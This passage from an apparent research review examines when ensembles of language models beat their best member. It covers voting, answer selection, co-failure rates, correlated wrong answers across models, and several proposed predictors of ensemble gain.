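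Chen then examined every subset of two or more models from the matched band of six (57 subsets) and from a larger band of nine (502 subsets). Once Chen controlled for accuracy, subsets with lower error correlation tended to gain more over their best member, as theory predicts, but the slope was not significant after allowing for the small number of models. The six models were also only loosely matched, since the weakest was 12.5 points below the strongest. Chen describes the mechanism as supported in one setting but not established.

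### Selecting, voting and writing with the same team

The break-even formula also implies that a team can win or lose depending on how the system combines its answers. Maryanskyy and colleagues tested this on 42 open-ended tasks, such as debugging, policy analysis and fiction. They compared each method's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means no gain.

| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
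|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three judge models select an answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Claude Opus three times | Three judge models select an answer | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet writes a new answer | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original judges had selected the winning answers in the first two rows, which favours those rows. Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with two judges that had taken no part in selection. The ranking stayed almost the same, but the differences shrank. The method in the third row, which is the closest to consensus decoding, gained nothing from the diverse team. Unlike in MBR decoding, the team members judge which answer is best.

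In an unplanned comparison, replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate under judge selection from 0.810 to 0.929, and from 0.611 to 0.726 with the independent judges. A strong selector can reject a weak member's poor answers and still pick its occasional good one, whereas with a vote or a similarity score, every member's output influences the choice.

Maryanskyy and colleagues hypothesise that differences in the combining step explain why Wang and colleagues favoured diverse proposers and Li and colleagues did not, but the choice of the repeated model is a simpler explanation. Maryanskyy and colleagues' result for writing a new answer also contradicts both earlier papers, in which this beat selecting an existing one. This may be because Claude Sonnet, which wrote the final text, was a smaller and weaker model than the Claude Opus baseline. Their theoretical model also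 assumes that repeated samples from one model leave a selector nothing to choose between, which fits the second row of their results but not the 7.1 points that WizardLM gained from its own samples.

### Small models from different families

Another way to test whether the members' strength or their variety matters more is to build teams according to strength. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) sorted small open models into strong, middle and weak tiers by their single-answer accuracy. They formed 80 teams of three models from different families, covering every combination of tiers. Each team debated its answers for three rounds, and they matched each debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member.

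Debating teams averaged 93.7% accuracy with three strong models, 87.0% with three middle ones and 75.6% with three weak ones. Mixed-tier teams fell in between, in order of their members' strength, and voting produced the same order. Debate scored about one point below voting on average. Like the regression of Li and colleagues, these figures measure accuracy rather than gain, so a strong effect of member quality is expected.

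Some weaker teams gained a lot. On questions of general knowledge and common sense, Ferreira and colleagues found 19 combinations of team and task in which a debating team beat its best member by at least 10 points, with an average gain of 16.4 points from the vote. But the vote used nine answers, while the baseline was a single answer from the best member. Across all 23 models in the study, voting over nine samples from the same model raised average accuracy from 69.9% to 76.8% on MMLU and from 72.6% to 80.6% on CommonsenseQA. Repeated sampling could therefore account for a considerable part of the mixed teams' gain, and the 19 cases were selected for their large gains.

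## Surveys of large pools of language models

In the previous experiments, researchers chose which models to combine. A survey instead collects dozens of models' answers to the same questions and calculates what every possible group of them would have scored. This shows how often a mixture helps when its members aren't picked by hand, and how often all the models fail together.

### Every group of three in three pools

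Kim tested 30 models on MMLU-Pro, 22 on TruthfulQA and 20 on MuSiQue. TruthfulQA has multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, and MuSiQue has free-form questions that take several steps of reasoning through a set of documents. On MMLU-Pro, the models' accuracies ranged from 49.4% for GPT-4o mini to 85.4% for Qwen3.6 Plus.

Kim then formed every group of three models and counted a group as correct on a question if at least two of its models answered correctly. The baseline was the group's strongest model on the same questions.

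| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Groups of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Oracle beats the best member | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vote beats the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average gain over the best member | −3.7 points | −2.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Vote beats a best member chosen on other questions | 16.15% | 12.81% | 3.42% |

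In every group, a weaker member correctly answered at least one question that the strongest member missed, so an oracle that picked the right answer whenever any member gave it would always have beaten the strongest member. The vote seldom beat the strongest member, because the two weaker members overturned its right answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones.

The last row of the table gives the results when each group's best member is chosen without hindsight. Kim chose the member on a random half of the questions, measured the gain on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. On MMLU-Pro, the chosen member was not the strongest on the other half in about 16% of cases. This makes the baseline easier to beat, but the vote still lost to it or tied with it in at least five groups out of six.

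The MuSiQue vote is partly hypothetical, because members can word the same right answer differently, and an exact-match vote splits their support. When Kim counted votes by identical answers, after removing trivial differences in form, only 3 of the 1,140 groups beat their best member, compared with 7 under the original rule.

### Disagreement with and without a control for accuracy

Among these groups, those whose members disagreed more tended to gain less over their best member. The rank correlation between disagreement and gain was −0.69 on MMLU-Pro, −0.62 on TruthfulQA and −0.59 on MuSiQue. Groups with more Jaccard error overlap tended to gain more, with correlations of +0.52 to +0.54. Taken at face value, these correlations would favor choosing models that fail on the same questions.

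Differences in accuracy explain much of this pattern, because a weak member both raises disagreement and harms the vote. To isolate the effect of disagreement, Kim calculated partial rank correlations that control for members' accuracy.

The calculation ranks all groups by gain, diversity, best-member accuracy and mean accuracy. One regression predicts each group's gain rank from its two accuracy ranks, and another predicts its diversity rank from the same two. If the accuracies predict that a group ranks 1,000th for diversity, counting from the lowest, but it ranks 1,200th, then 200 places of its diversity rank are unexplained. The partial rank correlation measures whether groups with unexplained diversity also tend to have unexplained gain.

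In the table, each cell gives the raw rank correlation with gain, followed by the partial one.

| Measure | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | −0.690 → +0.290 | −0.621 → +0.246 | −0.585 → −0.130 |
| Strict diversity | −0.675 → +0.324 | −0.571 → +0.239 | −0.425 → +0.006 |
| Double-fault rate | −0.482 → −0.398 | −0.299 → −0.515 | −0.182 → −0.175 |
| Jaccard error overlap | +0.517 → −0.209 | +0.544 → −0.179 | +0.518 → +0.163 |
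| Focal diversity | −0.486 → +0.106 | −0.499 → +0.085 | −0.598 → −0.335 |

Among groups with similar best and mean accuracy, the correlation between disagreement and gain changes from negative to positive on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The theory of voting predicts a positive correlation. On MuSiQue, the correlation moves towards zero but stays negative.

The double-fault rate is negatively related to gain in every cell. The rows for disagreement and double faults are not independent evidence, because at a fixed mean accuracy more disagreement necessarily means fewer double faults. The negative sign also follows partly from the arithmetic of a three-member vote. The size of the relation is an empirical result, and it differs a lot between benchmarks.

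Some of the remaining correlation is an effect of accuracy, because the best and mean accuracies determine the sum of the two weaker members' accuracies but not how that sum is split between them.

| Weaker members | Mean double-fault rate | Gain over the best member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.060 | −0.003 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.057 | +0.004 |

The two groups have the same best and mean accuracy, and errors are independent in both, but the group with fewer double faults gains more. When Kim controlled for all three accuracies instead of the best and the mean, the partial correlation for double faults shrank from −0.398 to −0.284 on MMLU-Pro, from −0.515 to −0.204 on TruthfulQA and from −0.175 to −0.065 on MuSiQue.

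Kim also tested whether diversity measured on some questions helps to predict the gain on others. For each of 20 random splits, Kim fitted a regression on one half of the questions and used it to predict each group's gain on the other half.

| Share of variation in gain explained (*R*²) | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and mean accuracy | 0.538 | 0.394 | 0.592 |
| Best and mean accuracy, plus double-fault rate | 0.562 | 0.448 | 0.600 |
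| All three accuracies | 0.595 | 0.510 | 0.650 |
| All three accuracies, plus double-fault rate | 0.591 | 0.499 | 0.647 |

Adding the double-fault rate to the best and mean accuracy improved the predictions a little. Adding all three accuracies improved them more, and then also adding the double-fault rate made them slightly worse. The other four measures also added nothing useful to the three accuracies. This test uses the same groups on both halves, so it covers new questions but not new models.

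### What overlapping groups can establish

Kim's groups overlap heavily, since each of the 30 models on MMLU-Pro belongs to 406 of the 4,060 groups. Kim therefore avoided significance tests and measured how much the results depend on the pool. Each of 1,000 repetitions drew 30 models at random with replacement (22 and 20 on the other two benchmarks), dropped the duplicates, and recalculated the correlation from the remaining groups. With best and mean accuracy controlled, the middle 95% of the correlations for double faults ran from −0.517 to −0.121 on MMLU-Pro, from −0.656 to −0.241 on TruthfulQA, and from −0.335 to +0.050 on MuSiQue. For disagreement, the range excluded zero on MMLU-Pro and just reached zero on TruthfulQA. These ranges reflect chance in the choice of models but not in the choice of questions.

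The MuSiQue result is especially fragile. In an earlier pool, which contained 12 of the same models, the partial correlation for double faults was slightly positive, and no group of three beat its best member.

Kim dropped every question on which some model had no readable answer. The remaining questions were easier, with accuracy on MMLU-Pro almost 19 points higher than on the dropped ones. When Kim instead kept, for each group, all the questions its three members had answered, the share of groups that beat their best member fell from 9.95% to 7.78%. On TruthfulQA, the correlation after controlling for all three accuracies ranged from −0.204 to −0.038, depending on how Kim read the answers and handled missing ones. Kim discarded an earlier version of the TruthfulQA test in which the correct answer always came first.

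The finding that votes rarely beat the best member is much more robust than any of the correlations. When only the nineteen models that appear in all three pools were used, votes beat the best member in 10.0%, 4.3% and 0.7% of cases. But the finding applies to pools of very unequal models with equal votes, so it does not contradict Chen's matched-quality test, in which a mixture had an advantage over repeated samples from one model.

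### Questions that every model fails

The co-failure rate limits the accuracy of any method that returns one of the members' answers, and it depends strongly on the kind of task. Chen measured it on several benchmarks. The pools included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models, from 21 developers in all.

| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong | Co-failure rate (95% interval) | Best single model |
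|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1) | 83.6% |
| Hardest competition maths (MATH-Hard) | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3) | – |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6) | 82.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to 3) | 84.6% |
| The same science questions, free form | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0) | – |

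An oracle that always selected the best answer from 67 models would score 94.8% on MATH-500, only 11.2 points above the best single model. On multiple-choice GPQA, an oracle would score 100%, a gain of 15.4 points.

Much of the extra room on multiple-choice questions may not be real, because lucky guesses raise the oracle's score without helping a vote. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, they would all be wrong on only about three questions in ten million, so the co-failure rate can be zero even when no model can really answer some of the questions.

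To test the effect of the format, Chen removed the options from the GPQA questions and had the models write their own answers. Five language models judged each answer against the reference answer by majority vote, and no judge graded answers from its own model. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. On 10 of the 79 questions, all 18 models in the free-form test were wrong.

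The size of this effect is uncertain. The co-failure rate is 3.8% if one judge's approval is enough to count an answer as right, and 24.1% if all five judges must approve. Only 79 questions had answers from all 18 models. The models did worse on the questions Chen excluded, so the true rate is probably higher. But the free-form pool had 18 models and the multiple-choice pool had 52, and smaller pools fail together more often. Chen does not report a multiple-choice rate for the same 18 models, so the change of format may not explain the whole difference. Still, the rate was above zero on every free-form task, including mathematics and programming, which used no judges.

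A pool's ceiling on a multiple-choice benchmark is a poor guide to free-text tasks, where a system that votes over answers probably has less to gain from perfect selection than multiple-choice results suggest. Free-form answers also help consensus, because they can be wrong in many more ways and a plurality vote gains when wrong answers scatter. Neither Chen nor Kim measured which effect is larger.

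Translations and summaries vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, so "every member fails" has no exact meaning for them. The nearest equivalent of the oracle is a selector that always picks the best candidate in the pool. Its advantage over the best member depends on how much the quality of the candidates varies from one input to the next.

The gap between the best single model and the oracle can also be hard to close. In a pool of 15 models tested on a mix of easier benchmarks, the best model scored 92.3% and the oracle 96.7%. Chen trained three routers to predict which model should answer each question. On held-out questions, the best router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, and the other two routers scored lower than the single model. A fourth router, a language model given each question and a description of every model's strengths, sent every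 question to the best model.

### Shared wrong answers

A vote suffers most when members give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. (The first author is Elliot Kim, not the Kim who compared the diversity measures.) They used two public leaderboards, HELM with 71 models and Hugging Face with 349, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

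| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong option by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Conditioning on failure prevents two accurate models from looking alike just because both are usually right.

More accurate models agreed more often in their mistakes. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression of the agreement rate on both models' accuracies and on whether the two had the same developer. On HELM, it implies that two models from different developers choose the same wrong option 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% of the time if each is one standard deviation less accurate. Sharing a developer adds only about 2 points on HELM. The pattern is weaker on Hugging Face, where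 the corresponding figures are 45% and 39%, while a shared developer adds 7 points and a shared architecture 8. Goel and colleagues, using CAPA, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Some of the link with accuracy may come from the questions, since strong models fail mainly on hard ones, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally wrong and does not account for question difficulty. The cause matters little for a vote, because the shared wrong answer wins either way.

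A successful vote needs members that are about equally good and that make different errors. These results put the two conditions in conflict, because the best models are the ones worth matching but also tend to share wrong answers. Choosing models from different developers helps less than we might expect. In Chen's 15-model pool, the average error correlation on the easier mix was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

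Models with different names can also be nearly identical. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both failed about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two are related. Checking how often two models agree when both are wrong would reveal such a pair before anyone paid to run both.

When every model in a pool gets a question wrong, the share that choose the same wrong answer varies widely. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed 160 of the roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, or 1.3%. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, so on some questions all 37 models gave the same wrong answer.

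Models also make similar errors outside multiple choice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 on the 414 questions that passed a check for leaked answers. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the three models' errors vary equally, averaging the forecasts reduces the error variance by only 15%. The reduction would be 67% if the errors were independent and 47% to 60% at the human correlations. Part of the correlation between the models' errors may come from chance in the events themselves, which affects every forecast of the same event.

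Kim and colleagues also studied the trade-off between accuracy and variety in a simulated job market, where firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms more often hired the applicants that people had rated highest when each firm used a recent model from a different developer than when each used a model drawn at random from a pool of 20. The recent models were more accurate but also more alike. The simulation had only 30 applicants and 15 firms, so it illustrates the trade-off without measuring it precisely.

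### A law benchmark and a bioengineering benchmark

In two applied benchmarks, researchers polled the models they had tested. In one, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. All of them were right on 95 questions, none was right on five, and they split on the other 205.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weakest model | 57.7% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
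| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Oracle | 98.4% |

The vote was 9.7 points more accurate than the average member, but four members were more accurate than the vote. The best model was significantly better than each of the others, so its lead over the vote is unlikely to be due to luck in selecting the best model after the fact.

The paper attributes the loss to correlated errors, since the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option. Unequal quality is at least as plausible a cause. Nine of the 15 models scored below 76%, and each one's vote counted as much as the best model's. The paper also concludes that no unsupervised rule could recover the correct answers in the pool, but it tested only an equal-weight vote. A vote among the four strongest models would have helped separate the two explanations.

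Similarity between the models' answers followed capability more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two weakest models' answers were unlike those of all the others. Selecting for distinctness would therefore have picked the weakest models in this pool.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, found the same problem when they used error consistency to measure the similarity of 21 models on 359 multiple-choice bioengineering questions. The strongest reasoning models clustered together, succeeding and failing on many of the same questions. The least accurate models agreed with the competent ones barely more often than expected by chance, but they were too weak to help much in a vote.

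Ye and colleagues compared two ways of choosing an ensemble: taking the models that were most accurate individually, or testing every possible group and keeping the one that scored highest.

| Ensemble size | Most accurate models | Number of possible groups | Best group in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 21 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 1,330 | 0.916 |
| 5 | 0.911 | 20,349 | 0.925 |
| 7 | 0.911 | 116,280 | 0.922 |

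The five most accurate models together gained 1.1 points over the best single model, or about four more correct answers. The three most accurate gained nothing, and two of them were versions of the same model, Grok 4 Fast. The best group of five gained 2.5 points, or about nine answers. Ye and colleagues describe this last gain as an upper limit, because they chose and scored the group on the same questions. With more than 20,000 possible groups, some would do well by luck.

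That group combined three strong models with GPT-oss-20B and Qwen-3.5-0.8B, a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that small models can sometimes add useful votes. A weak fifth member can do little harm, since its vote matters mainly when the other four are split. But the result would need to be tested on new questions before anyone could conclude that the small model helped.

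Both benchmarks also show that a question every model fails may be flawed. Among the hardest Colombian questions, some referred to a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. For BioEVAL, experts reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly, mixed with 20 that every model answered correctly, without knowing which were which. They asked for 16 of the hard questions to be changed or removed, but for only 5 of the easy ones to be changed. Ye and colleagues excluded all 21 before calculating the results, which left only one question that every model had failed. Co-failure rates from benchmarks without such a review may therefore overstate how often models share a real weakness. In the programming test, Chen reduced this risk by keeping only problems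 whose accepted reference solution passed the grader.

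## Tests of forecasting the gain in advance

Researchers calculated the survey figures when they already had every model's graded answers. Someone choosing models for a new system needs an estimate before running the ensemble, so a useful predictor cannot rely on the ensemble's outputs. It must stay accurate on data that was not used to build it, such as new questions from the same test, a different kind of task, or models that did not exist at the time. It must also predict the gain better than the models' individual accuracies alone. In Kim's held-out regression, none of the five diversity measures did so to any useful degree.

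### The swap law

Ali derived a formula for the gain from pairing two models. The more accurate model is the primary, with accuracy *p*, and the other is the secondary, with accuracy *q*. Each model answers every question 24 times, and its own answer is the one it gives most often. The system adds up both models' votes, counting each of the secondary's votes as a fraction of a vote. The lift is the gain in accuracy of this combined vote over the primary alone.

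Every question falls into one of four groups. The rescue mass is the share of questions that only the secondary gets right, where pooling can add a correct answer. The damage mass is the share that only the primary gets right, where pooling can lose one. The models are both right or both wrong on the rest. If the pool converts a fraction α of the rescue mass and loses a fraction γ of the damage mass, then

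$$\text{lift} = \alpha \times \text{rescue mass} - \gamma \times \text{damage mass} + \text{corrections}$$

The corrections come from the other two groups, the questions that both models get right and those that both get wrong. If the right answer leads in both models' votes, it also leads in the pool, so questions in the first group can change only where a model's own vote was tied. Questions in the second group can become right. Suppose the right answer gets 11 of 24 votes from each model, while the other 13 go to a different wrong answer in each. With equal weights, the right answer wins the pool by 22 votes to 13. In Ali's data, each correction averaged less than 0.12 points on every benchmark.

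We can calculate both masses from a few numbers. The primary's accuracy is the share both get right plus the damage mass, and the secondary's is the share both get right plus the rescue mass. Subtracting one from the other shows that the damage mass exceeds the rescue mass by exactly *p* − *q*. The rescue mass follows from adjusted phi, which compares it with the *q*(1 − *p*) that independent errors would produce:

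$$\text{rescue mass} = q\,(1-p)\,(1-\varphi_{\mathrm{adj}}), \qquad \text{damage mass} = \text{rescue mass} + (p-q)$$

Suppose models A and B have accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 and an adjusted phi of 0.286. The rescue mass, the share of questions that B gets right and A gets wrong, is 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.714 = 0.10. The damage mass, the share that A gets right and B gets wrong, is larger by the 0.10 gap in accuracy, so it is 0.20. A perfect selector would gain 10 points over A. Voting improves on A only if the fraction of the rescue mass it gains is more than twice the fraction of the damage mass it loses.

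How readily the secondary model's votes overturn the primary's wrong answer depends on how consistently each model gives the same answer. Suppose each of the secondary's votes counts as two-thirds of a vote, which Ali calls a 40:60 split. The primary gives a wrong answer 14 times and the right one 10 times, while the secondary gives the same wrong answer 6 times and the right one 18 times. The right answer then wins by 22 to 18. If the primary had given the wrong answer 20 times and the right one 4 times, the wrong answer would have won by 24 to 16.

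Ali estimated α and γ by pooling the votes of 45 pairs of models on one benchmark. The 40:60 vote converted 33.8% of the rescue mass and lost 16.5% of the damage mass. The two situations mirror each other, so the difference suggests that models repeat their answers more consistently when they are right. With these rates, the forecast gain for A and B is 0.034 − 0.033, or about 0.1 points.

The formula also handles the weakened B from the earlier comparison of measures, where B's accuracy falls to 0.50 and adjusted phi falls to 0. Nearly every diversity score rises in that example, but the formula forecasts a loss of 3.2 points because the damage mass grows to 0.40 while the rescue mass stays at 0.10.

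### Ten models on three benchmarks

Ali tested the formula on ten open-weight models with 20 to 31 billion parameters. Ali calibrated it on 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of graduate-level subjects, then kept α and γ fixed and applied them to the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and to 98 digital-forensics questions. For the forensics questions, the models examined disk images and network recordings with software tools and wrote free-text answers.

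The table gives each quantity's rank correlation with the lift that the 45 pairs actually achieved at a 40:60 split.

| Predictor | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with fixed α and γ | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Rescue mass alone | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy gap alone | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.80 |
| Adjusted phi alone | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Raw phi alone | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

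Raw phi explained at most 9% of the variation in lift on any benchmark. The rescue mass alone predicted lift better than the full formula on both multiple-choice tests. The full formula's advantage is that it did not do badly on any benchmark, whereas the rescue mass did much worse on forensics, where the models differed widely in accuracy and the damage term mattered more.

Ensemble diversity ranks pairs better than it predicts the size of the gain. On GPQA Diamond, its typical error was 1.9 points, compared with 1.7 points for predicting no gain for every pair. Each question there is worth half a point, so the measured gains are noisy.

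The formula still needs graded answers from both models on the new task, since *p*, *q* and adjusted phi depend on them. Researchers with several graded answers per question can calculate the pooled vote directly. On SuperGPQA, calculating the vote from two samples per model ranked the pairs with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for the formula on the same samples. The formula is useful when each model has answered each question only once. A 40:60 vote over single answers always returns the primary's answer, so there is no lift to measure, but the formula's ranking still had a correlation of 0.73.

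The 40:60 vote beat the primary for only 20 of 45 pairs on SuperGPQA, 11 on GPQA Diamond and 7 on forensics, where the average pair lost 3.5 points. The largest lift on SuperGPQA, 2.7 points, came from Magistral-Small and MedGemma-27B, which each scored about 47%. Their vote was almost 19 points below Gemma-4-31B, the best single model, which scored 69.0%. A high forecast lift therefore identifies a pair that improves on its own members, but a model outside the pair may be much better.

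The secondary's weight also mattered. In a separate test, Ali chose each pair's weight on 40% of the SuperGPQA questions and measured lift on the other 60%, over 500 random splits. The chosen weights gave an average lift of +0.51 points, compared with −0.77 for equal votes.

In the forensics test, Ali counted all correct free-text answers as one answer, however the models worded them, but grouped wrong answers only when their text matched. A deployed system could not do this without knowing the correct answers, so voting would probably gain less in practice. The same ten models took all three tests, so the correlations show transfer between tasks but not to other models.

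### Choosing models by mutual information

Turkmen and colleagues used the dependence between models to choose which ones to combine, not to forecast the gain for a fixed pair. Their method builds a group one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the correct label. It measures this with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A balanced true-or-false label has one bit of uncertainty.

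Suppose the group already contains model A, which is right 85% of the time and supplies 0.39 bits of information. Two other models could be added.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Errors | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.83 | On every question A misses, and on 2% more | 0.005 bits |
| C | 0.78 | Independent of A's | 0.126 bits |

C adds over 25 times as much information as B, despite being 5 points less accurate, because B almost always gives the same answer as A. Adding C does not yet make the group more accurate, since A is more likely to be right when A and C disagree. The benefit appears when a third model can agree with C and outvote A.

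For a candidate *j* and a group *S*, Turkmen and colleagues split the new information into three parts, assuming that errors do not depend on whether the correct label is true or false:

$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_j) - I(X_j; X_S) + I(E_j; E_S)$$

The new information a candidate model adds about the correct label equals the information in its own answers, minus the overlap between its answers and the group's, plus the overlap between their errors. The last term is added because a combination rule can use a regular pattern of errors once it has learned the pattern. Ordinary diversity heuristics use only the first two terms, so they penalise strong models for agreeing with each other.

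Turkmen and colleagues tested this on their true-or-false medical exam questions. Every method began with the most accurate of the twelve models, GPT-5-chat, at 83.1%. Choosing by accuracy alone then added three more OpenAI models. Their method added GPT-4.1 and then chose Qwen3-235B, which was 77.4% accurate, over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, because latent error correlations were around 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The two-term heuristic gave too little weight to accuracy, and its second and third choices were only 66.0% and 66.8% accurate.

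With five models, the error rate was 16.3% for their method and 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9% in one of the runs, so the gain over the best member was probably about half a point. On MMLU, with six models, the error rate was 14.1% for their method and 14.9% for the six most accurate models.

These results require a lot of graded data. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of the questions to estimate the information terms and to learn the combination rule, which looks up the more likely label for each pattern of answers. Five models can produce 32 patterns and twelve can produce 4,096, many of which rarely occur in the data. Larger groups therefore did worse, even though extra answers cannot remove information. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the graded ones, so the experiment does not show whether a chosen group would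 also do well on another task.

### Adding diversity to an accuracy score

Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, also select models from graded questions, but they tested the choice on further benchmarks. Their score for a team combines the members' average accuracy on the task with two measures of diversity. The first is one minus the average of Yule's *Q*, the pairwise measure that Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended. The second is how differently the members spread their probabilities over the answer options, measured by a distance that runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. They put all three quantities on a common scale and weight them 1, 0.13 and 0.05, so accuracy dominates. To reduce noise, they average the two diversity measures over several tasks.

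Each team had three members, chosen from eleven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their answers were combined by a rule that learns from graded questions how much weight to give each member. The table shows average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model, vote over three samples | 71.94% |
| Random team of three | 71.94% |
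| Team built up to score well on the development questions | 74.65% |
| Three most accurate models | 74.72% |
| Score with accuracy and diversity | 75.52% |

Combining three accurate models scored 2.8 points higher than the single model, although part of that gain may come from the learned combination rule. Using the diversity score to choose the team added another 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1.16. On four of the seven benchmarks, this gave the same team as choosing by accuracy alone, so the additional gain came entirely from the other three, where it averaged 1.87 points.

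The row for the team built on development questions shows a method that uses the graded data directly. In Ali's test, direct calculation beat the formula, but here the indirect score did better. One possible reason is that direct selection among many teams partly rewards luck, while the pairwise measures, which are averaged over tasks, vary less.

The gain was 0.66 points when the system averaged the members' probabilities and 0.24 when it multiplied them. Under a second learned combination rule, the team chosen with diversity scored lower on MMLU-Pro than the three most accurate models, 47.10% against 47.28%. On six held-out benchmarks, the average advantage over the accuracy-only team shrank from 0.80 to 0.31 points. The method also needs each model's probabilities for the answer options, so it can't be used with many commercial models.

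### A predictor that needs no correct answers

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou asked whether ordinary chat answers contain enough information to show which models will make the same mistakes. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well one model's text helps to compress another's. For two answers *x* and *y*, with *C* the compressed length in bytes, the distance is

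$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

Suppose the answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they share many phrases and patterns, they might compress to 600 bytes together, which gives a distance of 0.40. If they share little, they might compress to 850 bytes together, which gives a distance of 0.90.

The length of the answers and the characters they contain also affect this distance. To remove their effect, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every answer, which keeps the length and characters but destroys their order. They then predicted the distances between the original answers from the distances between the shuffled ones. The score for a pair of models is the original distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over the prompts. A positive score means that the two models order and structure their text more differently than length and characters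 would suggest. Tieman and Markou call this inferred generative-process diversity, though the score is based only on the text and cannot show how a model works internally.

They compared the scores with the models' errors on ten benchmarks, none of which used the chat prompts. Pairs with higher scores gave the same wrong answer less often, but the relation was modest. After they controlled for accuracy and for how much the answers differed in meaning, the average partial rank correlation was −0.216, and it was negative on every benchmark. The average weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with stronger models for comparing meanings, and it was also weaker with two common compression programs that capture less of a text's order.

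Tieman and Markou examined all 501,942 ensembles of five models. They picked the 200 with the highest Vendi score, calculated from the chat answers alone, and compared them with random ensembles of about the same accuracy. An ensemble answered only when at least three of its models agreed.

| Per 100 questions, average of ten benchmarks | Most diverse groups | Groups of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
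| Correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The most diverse groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers. The 95% intervals for the differences in wrong answers (−2.17 to −0.35) and correct answers (+0.10 to +1.57) both exclude zero. Choosing groups by differences in meaning removed fewer wrong answers. When four of five members had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer.

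The diversity score can be computed without correct answers, but Tieman and Markou used graded questions to match the groups on accuracy. Someone with only chat transcripts could not tell whether the most diverse group also contained weak models. The study compared ensembles with each other, so it does not show whether either kind of group beats its best member.

### Eight ways of choosing a pool

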